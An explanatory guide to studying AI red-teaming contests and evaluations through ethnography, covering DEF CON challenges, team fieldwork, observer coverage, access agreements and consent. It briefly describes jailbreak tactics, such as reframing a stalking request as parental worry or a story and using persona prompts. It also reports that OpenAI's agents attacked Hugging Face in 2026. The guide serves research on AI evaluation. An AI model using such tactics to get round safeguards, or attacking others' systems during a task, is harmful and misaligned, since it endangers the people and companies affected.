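# Studying AI Evaluation Events with Ethnography: Field Notes, Prompts and Outputs

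## What AI evaluation events are and what ethnography does with them

An AI evaluation event is a bounded occasion on which people test an AI system under set rules. It may be a contest at a conference, a workshop for specialists or a test session inside a company. In ethnography, researchers study people by spending time among them and writing down what they do and say. Some researchers now study AI evaluation events this way. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 26 interviews and on observation at three public events to describe how people test generative AI, which produces text or images on request.

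Unlike most places where ethnographers work, these events leave a nearly complete written record of their main activity. The testing software stores what every participant typed and how the system responded. An ethnographer who attends therefore has to show what being there adds to that record.

### Red-teaming and its vocabulary

Most evaluation events are red-teaming exercises, in which participants try to make an AI system behave badly in order to find its faults. As early as the 1960s, the US military used the term "red team" for the side that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, against a blue team that represented the United States. The term spread to computer security, where it described teams that simulate break-ins, and from there to AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in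 an AI system". In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found this definition too vague to guide anyone because it leaves open which faults to look for, who should take part and how to report the results.

As Singh and colleagues describe it, the work usually has four steps. Organisers gather a group of people, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and then analyse what came up. The systems tested are mostly large language models, programs that generate text in reply to text. In the third step, participants mostly type prompts, and the system replies with outputs. A conversation is one unbroken exchange between a participant and a system, however long. The prompt log stores these conversations with times and identifiers. A participant who thinks a conversation contains a fault can send it in as evidence, which makes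 it a submission. A grader, who may be a person or a program, decides whether it counts. Facilitators brief the participants and help them during the event, largely by talking, so little of their work is recorded in the log.

People in the field disagree about whether such testing deserves the name. A security practitioner whom Singh and colleagues call Gavin told them his community gets "really salty" when others use the name for tests of fairness or ethics. Another, Will, thought much of the current work was ordinary checking that companies should have finished before release. An observer can expect to find both opinions at the same event, along with people who don't know about the dispute.

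There is also often no neutral way to decide what counts as a fault. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who design or reuse collections of test prompts, and argue that people construct harmfulness through their choice of prompts, categories and metrics. A wrong sum is wrong whoever grades it, but many tasks ask whether an answer is defamatory, is biased or excuses an abuse, and those results depend largely on the grader's judgment.

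### Kinds of evaluation event

The public contest is the most visible kind of evaluation event. Anyone who attends can join, and there are usually points or prizes. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024, according to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 participants prepared 200 "flaw reports" on a single language model over two days, and the organisers paid $7,400 in bounties. Other contests are held online. Gray Swan (2025), the company that ran a month-long challenge with the UK's AI Security Institute, counted 1.8 million attempts against 22 anonymous models, of which about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. This rate per attempt isn't comparable with a rate per report or per submission, because participants choose what they submit.

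An expert workshop recruits people for their knowledge of a subject rather than their skill at breaking software. The AI Democracy Projects, which Singh and colleagues describe, asked state and local election officials, researchers and journalists to judge how five language models answered questions about voting. An interface showed the five models' answers to the same prompt side by side, and the experts rated them for bias, accuracy, completeness and harmfulness. Smaller sessions can recruit people for their lived experience. In the Korean study *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), participants tried to elicit stereotypes about *jibangdae*, universities outside the Seoul area. The researchers gave them an introduction and optional prompt templates, surveyed them before and after the task, and then held a meditation break, an interview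 and a debriefing.

Company and contractor sessions are ordinary working days, but they too have a brief, a time limit and a product at the end. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in and around this work in China, including in-house and outsourced red-teamers, product managers and engineers who did the testing on top of another job. This group also includes crowdworkers, whom companies hire online by the task. In 2022 Anthropic reported on such work, in which it let crowdworkers judge for themselves what counted as harmful.

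For an outside review inside a laboratory, the developer picks and admits specialists in fields such as national security or medicine. Feffer and colleagues found in 2024 that these experts had fewer time limits than crowds did, and that developers sometimes let them test versions of a model without its safety guardrails. Findings on national security stayed unpublished. So these reviews probably include some of the most consequential testing, and outsiders know the least about how it goes.

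In the limiting case, an unattended automated run, one program writes the attacks, another answers, and often a third scores the result. Most published red-teaming methods are automated. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 190 were automated and 38 manual. The count covers publications, so it is weak evidence of how much manual testing is done privately. Somebody still has to write the instructions for an unattended run, and an ethnographer could watch that person work.

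### The contest at DEF CON 31

The Generative Red Team Challenge of August 2023 remains useful because a reporter, the organisers and a government official all described it, although its models are long out of date. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence hosted it over two and a half days at DEF CON 31 in Las Vegas. Eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, supplied language models. According to the organisers' press release, Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, Scale AI built the testing platform. Mislove, then an official in the White House science office, wrote that his colleagues helped design the tasks.

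Foreign Policy's *Inside the White House-Backed Effort to Hack AI* describes a room with 156 computers, where each participant got one for 50 minutes at a time. The organisers gave the models code names from the periodic table so that participants did not know whose system they were attacking. Participants chose from 21 tasks, each worth 20 to 50 points depending on difficulty. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, give the wording of every task. One task was to get the model to reveal a hidden credit card number, another was to make it get a sum wrong, and a third was to make it claim that some group of people is less "valuable" than others.

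A participant named Claire was working on the surveillance task, which called for instructions on following someone without their knowledge. She first asked for tips on staying safe outside her home and got platitudes. She then told the model she was worried about her child's behaviour online, and the reply was a lecture on the child's privacy. A request for a story about a stalker also failed, so she tried it on a different model. After some back-and-forth, that model produced a story in which a man got a woman's schedule using a fake email account. Claire decided this story was good enough to submit for grading.

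The slides list 17,469 conversations, with an average of 9.4 messages in each. Participants submitted 6,384 of them and graders accepted 2,702, which is 42.3% of submissions or 15.5% of conversations. The slides give an acceptance rate of 45.39%, which would fit a base of about 5,950 submissions, so perhaps the organisers left out some that nobody had graded yet. The winner had 21 of 24 submissions accepted, scored 510 points and received a graphics card.

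The number of participants is uncertain. The slides report 2,244 "distinct users", defined as individual participants. Foreign Policy reported 2,200 hacking sessions and said some people queued again for another turn. Both reports can be right only if a second turn did not count as a new session. Otherwise, some people were counted as more than one user. An observer who watched people sit down for a second turn could have found out which was the case.

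Participants' choice of tasks is also hard to interpret. The credit card task drew 2,350 conversations, while the "overcorrection" task, which required showing that a model treated a majority and a minority group inconsistently, drew 191. Feffer and colleagues argue that crowds under time pressure drift towards whatever is easy to break. The counts fit that explanation, but they would fit equally well if the credit card task had been near the top of the screen or if people in the queue had been talking about it.

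### Ethnography and thick description

Ethnographers rely mainly on participant observation, which means learning about a setting by being there and taking some part in what people do. At a contest, that could mean queuing, taking a turn at a keyboard, or helping at the door. They record what they see and hear in field notes, which are dated accounts written during the observation or soon after. Anthropologists traditionally stayed in the field for a year or more, but an evaluation event may last only a weekend. This is one reason teams sometimes divide up a large event and pool their notes, a practice called collaborative event ethnography.

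In *The Interpretation of Cultures*, the anthropologist Clifford Geertz (1973) defined ethnography by a kind of intellectual effort, which he called "thick description", rather than by these techniques. He took the term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, along with Ryle's example of boys who rapidly contract the lids of their right eyes. One boy has a twitch. Another is deliberately winking at a friend to send a message in a code they both know, without letting the others in on it. A third is making fun of the second boy's clumsy wink, and he may have rehearsed beforehand in front of a mirror. A camera would record the same movement every time. A thin description includes only that movement, while a thick description also includes what each boy was doing with it, which depends on codes the people present share.

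Descombes (2002), in *A confusion of tongues*, objected that Geertz changed Ryle's idea of thick description when he borrowed it. For Ryle, a thick description is a thin one with adverbial information added, so that "he closed one eye" becomes "he closed one eye, deliberately, as a signal". For Geertz, the ethnographer never has the thin layer, only the conflicting interpretations of the people involved. Ryle's version fits an evaluation event better than a Moroccan village, because the log already supplies a thin description of which characters came from which account at what time. Geertz's warning applies one step later, when someone labels a logged exchange an "attack" or a "success". The label is an interpretation, but it looks as factual as the timestamp.

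### One prompt at four tables

Suppose that four participants at such a contest each type the same invented prompt: "Be honest, are you a real person?"

The first participant is trying to get a model to claim that it is human, and she starts with this question. The second has just received an absurdly chatty answer about tax law and types the question to make his friend laugh. The third finished her own task ten minutes ago and is showing the man next to her where to type and how quickly the answer comes. The fourth has misread the task sheet and thinks his job is to find out which code names conceal human operators. The four entries in the log are identical. If the model replies that it is human, any of the four could submit the conversation, and the grader would have no reason to treat them differently.

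Something similar happened in 2023. The log of Claire's session would show a parent worried about her child, and only the reporter's account shows that the worry was a tactic. The reporter later asked eight models to describe a trek to Chandravalee Lake in India, a nonexistent lake with the name of the reporter's mother, and seven gave its altitude and directions. From the text alone, the request could have come from a misinformed tourist. The organisers ran into the same problem on a larger scale. In their report's executive summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), they say that the most successful strategies were hard to distinguish from ordinary prompting, and that innocent users may accidentally steer a model into a false answer. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026)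 describes a Singapore contest in which the simple question "Do you know any special words?" succeeded immediately in Khmer, while the English version of the task took over an hour.

For some purposes, the participant's intent is irrelevant. A developer who wants to know whether the model ever claims to be human can find the answer in the output, regardless of who asked or why. Intent matters more when someone calculates the rate of successful attempts. If jokes and demonstrations count as attempts and mostly fail, they lower the rate and make the model look more robust than it is against people who are trying to make it fail. Intent also matters when judging whether ordinary users are likely to encounter the fault. A careful reader of the log can often guess the intent correctly from evidence such as the earlier messages, the task the participant had selected and whether a submission followed,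 but the log contains no independent check on that guess.

Some of what shapes a session also happens before anyone types. *To Err is AI* records that the organisers opened the 2024 event by telling a packed room that the hackers would fail to find any flaws, a joke meant to spur them on. Feffer and colleagues concede in their 2026 review that in-person exercises may have included clarifying exchanges that the final reports do not capture. Such exchanges could matter, because in their simulations changing only the written instructions shifted the success rate of attacks, although language models carried out those attacks and people may respond differently. Spoken instructions at a live event reach everyone within earshot, and they may vary from one facilitator to the next.

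The practical question for anyone planning to take field notes at an evaluation event is what they can learn in the room that they couldn't learn from the log, and whether a short exit survey would provide it with less effort.

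## Planning a study of a short, crowded event

The anthropologist Robert Hackenberg summed up traditional fieldwork as "one man, one village, one year", though Aykut, Rödder and Braun (2024) treat this formula as partly a myth in *Collaborative Ethnography of Global Environmental Governance*. A red-teaming contest lasts a weekend and takes place in a hall full of strangers. At DEF CON 31, each participant left the terminal after 50 minutes, and an observer who spent the first day working out what was going on would have used two-fifths of the time for fieldwork.

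### Ethnography in days instead of months

A 2005 article by the sociologist Hubert Knoblauch brought the term "focused ethnography" into common use for ethnography based on short visits. As Aykut and colleagues summarise it, the researcher makes up for the shorter time in the field by collecting more data and analysing it more closely. The researcher uses recordings and transcripts as well as notes, and several people go through the material together. The researcher mostly observes, and takes part less than a traditional ethnographer would. Background knowledge has to replace the insider's knowledge that comes from living somewhere, and nobody can acquire that background in a few days on site. Most of the work therefore happens in the weeks before and after the event.

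For an AI contest, background knowledge includes the task sheet, the scoring rules and how the models usually refuse. An observer who doesn't know the scoring rules can't tell whether a participant who abandons a 50-point task has given up or made a sensible choice about how to use the time left.

Critics of focused ethnography say that it gives up the immersion that made ethnography worth doing, and with it the ability to follow how members of a group work out what things mean. Its defenders reply that some settings exist for only a few days, so nobody can study them for longer. That reply is fair for a contest that happens once, but weaker for a company's red team, which meets every week and which an ethnographer could join for a year if the company agreed.

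### Twenty-two researchers in Barcelona, seventeen in Nagoya

Collaborative event ethnography began with research on conservation politics. At a workshop in 2007, Peter Brosius, an anthropologist at the University of Georgia, and his colleagues concluded that they needed to study the people who set conservation policy as well as the places where it takes effect. Many of those people meet at large international conferences. According to Campbell, Gray and colleagues, Brosius credits Adam Henne with the idea of sending a team to one, though Henne couldn't go himself and sent a graduate student.

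The first attempt was at the Fourth World Conservation Congress, in Barcelona in October 2008, where 22 researchers worked for 13 days. *Collaborative Event Ethnography* (Brosius and Campbell, 2010) explains why the event was too large for one researcher. The opening forum drew 6,698 participants from 179 countries. The organisers had sorted the sessions into 12 themed "journeys", the formal schedule often ran from eight in the morning to eight at night, and informal meetings went on late into the night. The researchers took their solution from the conservation organisations and national delegations they had come to study, which send teams to such meetings, divide up the schedule and compare notes every day.

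The team prepared through weekly webinars on research questions, ethics and scheduling, with guests from the organisation that runs the congress. Each researcher studied a set of questions shared by the whole team and a topic of their own, such as biofuels. In Barcelona they split up to cover simultaneous sessions, typed their notes straight afterwards and emailed them to those who had been elsewhere. The whole group met every lunchtime. When some delegates started an unscheduled meeting at the back of the assembly hall about the biofuel motions, one researcher alerted another who was following the subject.

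The daily meetings also changed what the team looked for. One researcher remarked on how much of the congress was a performance. Others had seen similar things, and the staging of the event became one of the group's main interests. Most of the team noticed that the same people kept turning up at sessions on the same theme. The journeys were meant to help people find their way, but they also kept people with different views apart. Brosius and Campbell say that such shared observations gave them confidence that "a theme was, in fact, a theme".

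That confidence is only partly justified, because once a team has discussed a theme over lunch, its members will look for it in the afternoon. Their agreement at dinner is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between notes they wrote before they talked. A team can easily distinguish these two kinds of agreement if everyone files time-stamped notes before the debriefing. Anthrodendum's *See You Later, Thick Data* (2022) describes how a team used a shared platform that time-stamped each observation to check whether a tendency in one ethnographer's notes also appeared in the others'.

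Two years later, 17 researchers studied the tenth Conference of the Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity (COP10) in Nagoya, Japan. In *Studying Global Environmental Meetings to Understand Global Environmental Governance*, Campbell, Corson and colleagues (2014) describe their method there as a combination of rapid assessment, team ethnography and the ethnography of institutions. The work was more tightly organised this time. The project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, lists a nine-week course of readings, shared observation guides and 11 sub-teams, each led by a faculty member or postdoctoral researcher. Some researchers presumably belonged to more than one sub-team. The team also planned to collaborate on analysis and writing.

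Corson, Campbell and MacDonald (2014) give an example of what this made possible in *Capturing the Personal in Politics*. A delegate who negotiated the target for protected areas on behalf of Costa Rica also worked for Conservation International, a large conservation organisation. His position matched the higher targets his employer was pushing for elsewhere at the conference. Someone who attended only the negotiation might have recorded it as Costa Rica's view. Members of the sub-team on protected areas took notes separately at different sessions, and after the conference they challenged one another's interpretations until they had a common account.

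Teams observing evaluation events have a different problem from the one in Barcelona. The main activity often takes place in one room, and the prompt log records nearly everything participants type. If the organisers agree to share the log, observers don't need to copy prompts from screens and can pay attention to what participants say, the help they get and the moments when they stop typing.

### What went wrong, and what the critics say

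The Barcelona team collected its material as a group but mostly wrote it up individually, because academic careers reward that. Brosius and Campbell admit that this undermined the real value of the method, its insights across topics and sessions. They also say that their collection of papers fell short of the wider project's aim of finding out whether the idea of trade-offs could bring clarity to conservation. A team at an AI contest would do well to agree on a joint paper and its authors before anyone travels.

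Natasha Mauthner and Andrea Doucet, whom Aykut and colleagues discuss at length, raise a more basic objection to dividing the labour at all. They argue that observers know more than they write down, so a project loses something when junior staff observe and senior staff analyse. For example, a field note may say only that a participant laughed when the model refused. The observer may remember that it was a tired laugh after the sixth refusal, but a colleague who labels the note a month later won't know that. Mauthner and Doucet don't reject teams, but the observers need to take part in the analysis, which means paying them for much longer than a weekend.

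Teams also face internal difficulties. After ten years of such projects, Campbell, Gray and colleagues list five: seniority, gender, disciplinary training, credit for individual contributions and money. Aykut and colleagues report that members of the American group found that women tended to share more and richer data than men and did more of the tedious work, such as ethics applications and booking tickets. The cost of a study is also easy to underestimate. The National Science Foundation awarded the University of Georgia $123,647 for the Nagoya study, which covered a ten-day conference.

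Büscher (2014), in a response also titled *Collaborative Event Ethnography*, questioned how well the method serves the study of power. The concern applies at least as much to AI contests, where a developer may decide which model to supply, and on what terms, in a phone call months earlier. Eight observers on the floor would see the consequences of that call but might never learn about it.

A team needn't be large or well funded, though. In *Student/staff 'Collaborative Event Ethnography' at the Antiques Roadshow*, Weston and Djohari (2018) describe how undergraduates at Goldsmiths, University of London, joined postgraduates and staff to interview and observe people at a recording of the television programme in Kent. The undergraduates then helped to code and analyse the data. A university near a red-teaming contest could try something similar.

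### A ritual and a test

Conservation congresses are a useful model for logistics, but they are little help in understanding what sort of occasion a red-teaming contest is. The anthropologist Gabriella Coleman, who did long fieldwork among free-software programmers, offers one answer in *The Hacker Conference* (2010), where she treats hacker conferences as rituals. Hackers do much of their work together online, but at a conference they spend a few days eating, drinking, arguing and writing code in the same place, often on very little sleep. Coleman argues that the conference condenses and celebrates their everyday world.

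If Coleman is right, a contest at DEF CON is a poor sample of ordinary security work, because people are there partly to enjoy themselves and be seen by their friends. But an observer can learn what they admire by noting which exploits draw a crowd and which earn points but no interest. The organisers' joke in 2024 that the hackers would find no flaws also makes more sense as a taunt among people who know how to take it. Newcomers may have taken it literally, so an observer could usefully stand near some of them during the opening. Coleman's account fits a routine company test session much less well.

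The contest is also a test, and sociologists have asked for decades how people come to treat a test as evidence about the world outside it. Trevor Pinch argued in *Testing—One, Two, Three ... Testing!* (1993) that this depends on a judgement, which others can always dispute, that the test conditions are similar enough to the conditions of use. Donald MacKenzie's history of missile guidance, *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), describes one such dispute. The United States fired test missiles across the Pacific towards Kwajalein Atoll, and critics doubted that the results would hold for missiles flying over the Arctic to the Soviet Union.

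The 2023 contest raises the same kind of doubt. Graders accepted faults in 15.5% of conversations, but the contestants had 50 minutes, a list of tasks and a chance of a prize. Anyone who applies the figure to ordinary users has to argue that they behave like the contestants, and applying it to determined attackers requires an argument that 50 minutes is long enough. An ethnographer can find out who makes these arguments, and whether the people who designed the tasks had either group in mind.

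Noortje Marres and David Stark (2020) argue in *Put to the Test* that tests have become harder to separate from the world. Companies now try out self-driving cars on public streets and run experiments on the users of their websites, rearranging parts of social life to do so. Pinch's question suits a contest held in one place for a fixed time, but Marres and Stark's point becomes important when the model under test is already on sale, since participants may have used it before the contest. It also matters when officials and journalists attend, because the contest may then influence how companies and governments think testing should be done, regardless of what faults are found.

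### How much of a room observers can see

The room at DEF CON 31 had 156 terminals. Eight observers, each watching one screen, can cover about 5% of them at any moment. If each observer moves to a new terminal every ten minutes, each sees five in a 50-minute turn. Together they see 40 different terminals, about 26% of the total.

Moving around lets the observers see more people for less time each, but it doesn't increase the total amount they watch. Forty terminals for ten minutes each is 400 minutes, still about 5% of the 7,800 minutes of terminal time (156 × 50).

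The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, held a much smaller event with Humane Intelligence in October 2023. Forty postgraduate students in health and climate science tried to get a language model to produce scientific disinformation. The table compares the two rooms over 50 minutes, assuming that each person has a separate screen, that moving takes no time and that no two observers visit the same screen.

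| Arrangement | 156 terminals: people seen | 156 terminals: time seen | 40 participants: people seen | 40 participants: time seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One observer, staying put | 0.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| One observer, moving every 10 minutes | 3.2% | 0.6% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Eight observers, staying put | 5.1% | 5.1% | 20% | 20% |
| Eight observers, moving every 10 minutes | 25.6% | 5.1% | 100% | 20% |
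| Four pairs, moving every 10 minutes | 12.8% | 2.6% | 50% | 10% |

Whether an observer should move between participants depends on what the study is about. Some things are visible for most of a session, such as whether a person works alone or with a friend, and for these moving is about five times as productive as staying. An observer has to stay with one participant to see a strategy that develops over the whole session. In 2023, for example, Claire got her stalker story only after three failed approaches and a change of model, and an observer who left after ten minutes might have recorded only a woman asking for safety tips.

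Either way, observers have about a 5% chance of seeing any given brief incident, such as a facilitator giving someone the wrong rule. Suppose this happens once in every hundred sessions. Foreign Policy counted about 2,200 sessions at the contest, so there would be about 22 such incidents. Eight observers who stayed at one terminal per turn would watch about 113 full sessions in total, spending roughly 12 hours each, and could expect to see about one incident. They would also have about a 30% chance of seeing none, so not seeing a type of incident is weak evidence that it was rare.

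An observer's position can matter more than the number of observers. Someone who follows a facilitator hears nearly everything that facilitator tells participants, and one person at the opening briefing hears what everyone in the room hears. It makes sense to assign one or two team members to these positions and the queue, and the rest to the terminals. Observers don't need to record what participants can easily report about themselves, such as whether this is their second turn, because a survey can collect that from everyone.

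The team then has to decide whether to spread the remaining observers across the room or keep them at a few tables. Neighbours copy one another and overhear the same advice, so watching eight adjacent seats provides less information about the whole room than watching eight scattered ones, but much more about how a trick passes from one person to the next. For a study of the whole contest, the team could pick seat numbers at random beforehand, because observers left to choose will probably drift towards tables where people are laughing. For a study of how people learn to red-team, watching one or two tables from start to finish is better.

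Working in pairs halves a team's coverage, but it can still be worthwhile. More than 25 researchers studied the 2007 World Social Forum in Nairobi, and Aykut and colleagues describe how they paired French with Kenyan observers so that each would notice what the other missed. At a red-teaming event, the obvious pair is an ethnographer and someone whose job is to break software.

At a small event, by contrast, the risk is having too many observers. Eight could sit with all 40 of the Royal Society's students within an hour, but with one observer for every five students, the students would surely notice. Two or three observers would disturb the event less, and three who moved every ten minutes would still see 15 of the 40 students in each 50-minute period.

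### One event or several, and how far beyond the room

The conservation researchers came to think that studying a single conference was not enough. They followed The Economics of Ecosystems and Biodiversity, an initiative that tries to put an economic value on nature, through three meetings. According to Corson and colleagues, conservation biologists challenged the initiative in Barcelona in 2008. Its promoters presented it as a "paradigm shift" at Nagoya in 2010, and by the Rio conference of 2012 it had become a slogan displayed across the city. A team that attended only in 2010 would have seen the promotion without knowing that biologists had challenged the initiative two years earlier. *Assembling Global Conservation Governance* (2019) reports that the researchers refined their method over five events.

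Aykut and colleagues point out that a researcher who returns to the field can't be sure whether it has changed or only the researcher's view of it. They suggest that going back as a team, with the same or different members, may help to settle this. AI events do change a great deal. Developers replace their models within months, and the organisers at DEF CON awarded points for 21 set tasks in 2023 but offered bounties for flaw reports in 2024. A difference in success rates between those two years would be almost impossible to interpret. The change of rules is easier to study and possibly more interesting, since it shows what the organisers had come to regard as a fault.

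One event is enough for a narrower question, such as how the graders at a particular contest reach their decisions. Studying one event is also cheaper and doesn't depend on the organisers inviting anyone back. A study of how red-teaming is developing as a practice needs several events, and the researcher will probably spend less time on each.

A study can also cover the work done before and after the event. Brosius and Campbell warn against treating a meeting as an isolated event, because so much happens before it and between meetings. Before an AI contest, the organisers decide which faults earn points, which models to include and how long a turn lasts. Afterwards they grade the submissions, leave some out and write the report. A researcher who had sat with the organisers in 2023 could have asked them why their published acceptance rate doesn't match their own counts.

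However, an observer who has spent a month with the organisers may start to see the contest as they do, and participants may take that person for staff and speak less freely. A team can reduce the problem by assigning one member to the organisers and the others to the floor. A lone observer has to choose, and in a large room the organisers are the better choice for coverage, because one person sees less than 1% of the terminal time on the floor but could sit in on most of the meetings where the organisers write the tasks, and on much of the grading.

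## Getting access and protecting the people observed

A researcher who has decided where to observe from still needs permission to be there. At a public contest, anyone can queue, take a turn and write notes afterwards without telling anybody. This avoids negotiating access, but organisers are unlikely to share their log with someone who deceived them, and the people in the notes cannot refuse to be included. Asking openly takes longer and usually means accepting a role.

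### Roles a researcher can take

| Role | What the researcher sees | Cost in independence | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside observer | The floor, the queue and the opening briefing, but seldom the planning or grading | Small, though the organisers can withdraw the invitation | Who let the researcher in, and which rooms stayed closed |
| Participant | One session from the inside, including its time pressure | The researcher's own prompts become part of the results | The account, any prize, and any agreement signed |
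| Facilitator | The questions people ask when they are stuck | The researcher's advice changes what people type | What advice the researcher gave, and roughly how often |
| Organisers' historian | Planning meetings, draft tasks and much of the grading | The researcher depends on the organisers' goodwill | Who pays, who owns the notes and who reads the draft |
| Employee | Internal messages, disputes and ordinary working days | The employer can end the job and restrict publication | The job, any shares, and what the contract forbids |

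One person can hold several of these roles at once. Sander Schulhoff was "project historian" at the 2024 DEF CON contest, as he recounts in Learn Prompting's *What to Expect at Your First AI Red-Teaming Event* (2024). He also helped set up the experiments and advised participants on their prompts, often recommending the website of Learn Prompting, the company he founded. He writes that asking the model to play a persona, such as a professor researching hate speech, often worked. Readers can't tell how many participants tried this at his or the website's suggestion. The post is a short beginners' guide and doesn't claim to be research, but a researcher in the same position would need to keep a dated list of the advice they gave.

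A researcher who takes part should give the organisers their account name so that whoever analyses the log can exclude the researcher's conversations. The researcher should also read the participants' agreement before signing it, because a clause that forbids testers from publishing outputs would probably apply to field notes too.

*Audit Cards* (2025) offers a disclosure checklist drawn from a survey of 28 earlier works on AI evaluation. The checklist covers who the evaluators are, the scope of the evaluation, their methods, the resources they could access, how they protected the integrity of the process and who reviewed the results. Most of this also applies to ethnography. For example, under "resource access", an ethnographer would report which rooms they could enter and which parts of the log they received.

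Some companies now offer outsiders a position between visitor and employee. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would work as "embedded assessors" of its safety measures. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read Slack, where OpenAI's employees message one another. OpenAI's list of what assessors may see, in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, includes source code and training data, but an ethnographer would find the Slack messages more useful than both.

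Employees can read those messages, but they have more to lose. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI fired in 2026, had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the ostensible reason for the firings was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the firings were justified, researchers should assume that an employee who helps them is taking a larger risk than they are.

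### Terms to settle beforehand

The researcher and the organisers should agree on several points in writing while the researcher can still walk away:

- Which parts of the log the researcher will get, and when. Abandoned conversations and rejected submissions matter as much as accepted ones.
- Whether the researcher may match the log with field notes. Organisers who strip out seats and times to protect participants also make matching impossible.
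- Which names stay confidential, and for how long. A developer may reasonably want time to fix a fault before anyone describes it.
- Who may read the field notes.
- Who may cut text before publication, on what grounds and by what date, and whether the researcher may say that they did.

A review inside OpenAI in the summer of 2026 is a useful example, although it was a technical exercise, not an ethnography. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour. METR calls this "stress-testing". According to a Reuters report that CNA published in October, the two researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

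OpenAI received a 61-page internal report. The two nonprofits agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information from it. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they couldn't independently disclose the redactions, though they said they expected more transparency in future.

OpenAI had some reason to be careful. Reuters also reported that AI companies fear evaluators will take secrets to rivals. METR (2026), writing about its June evaluation of an OpenAI model, called it "very reasonable" for developers to check outside reports for accidental leaks. In that evaluation, METR had an "informal understanding" that OpenAI was checking for confidentiality and intellectual property. An informal understanding may not hold after a change of staff or an embarrassing finding, so the agreement should state the permitted reasons for cutting material.

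The escort and the company laptop would cause an ethnographer more trouble than the short public summary. If the field notes are on the company's laptop, the company can probably read them, so the researcher can't promise a tester that a complaint about a manager will stay private. The escort may also have heard the complaint. Hidden redactions are mainly a problem for readers, who can't tell whether a subject is missing because nobody observed it or because the company removed it. A researcher could ask the company to mark each cut visibly and give a one-word reason, such as "security".

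One of the four embedded assessors has since obtained better terms on this point. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team of six, who will spend four months inside OpenAI, can publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. In the terms thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

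Another of Apollo's terms would severely limit what an ethnography could report. Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This is a sensible check on claims about how a monitoring system works, because one engineer may be wrong. But ethnographers report what people say partly because it shows how they understand their work. OpenAI could hardly attest that a tester thought a grading rule was silly, though it could attest that the rule existed.

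Boise State Public Radio reports that Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list, even if the employee approached Apollo. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that it has a process for providing statements on things they learn informally, and that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. These arrangements don't help an employee who wants to talk to Apollo without OpenAI knowing.

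The agreement should also specify how much time the researcher gets. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three outside researchers investigated. Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that they had six days on site over three visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated "significantly worse" than that of human researchers. An ethnographer with two weeks to read a complete prompt log would also be tempted to delegate the analysis to AI.

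### Consent in a crowded hall

Organisers can let a researcher into the hall, but they can't consent for the people at the terminals. Asking 156 people for signatures would take up part of their 50 minutes and would still miss passers-by. US federal rules exempt some observation of public behaviour from full ethics review, for instance when the researcher records nothing that would readily identify people. A study that matches notes to individual accounts probably can't rely on that condition.

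One workable approach is to ask for more specific consent as the observation gets closer. The organisers announce the study at registration, on signs at the door and in the opening briefing, and the observers wear something that makes them easy to spot. This should be enough for notes about the room as a whole, such as how long the queue is or when a table bursts out laughing. Observers ask each person before watching their screen. They ask separately for permission to match their notes with the log, because someone may agree to be watched for ten minutes but object to the observer reading their whole session a month later.

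Refusing to be observed also has to be easy. A consent box in the contest's terms of use offers little choice to someone who has queued for an hour and thinks they will lose their turn if they leave it blank. Organisers can ask for research consent separately and set aside some seats where nobody is observed. A card with the seat number, the starting time and an email address lets people withdraw later, up to a stated date. In a company test session, the manager who approved the study shouldn't learn who declined.

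### How a seat and a time identify someone

The card works because a seat and a time together identify one person. At the 2023 contest, with 2,244 listed users and 156 terminals, a seat number alone would narrow the possibilities to about 14 people, and adding the time of day would usually narrow them to one. Someone could then find the name from a registration list, a dated photograph or a neighbour's memory.

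Some prompts reveal who wrote them even without a seat number. For example, anyone who knew the Foreign Policy reporter's family might have recognised who asked about a lake with the same name as the reporter's mother. Exact quotation is also risky because, if the organisers later publish the log, a reader can search it for a sentence quoted in the ethnography, find the account it came from and read everything else that person typed.

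Details that are harmless on their own can also identify someone when combined. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* reports that the researchers de-identified their data immediately. But it lists most participants' age, gender and occupation or field of study beside an identifier, and the same identifiers appear beside quotations about shame and hurt. A friend who knew that someone had taken part could perhaps work out which quotations were theirs.

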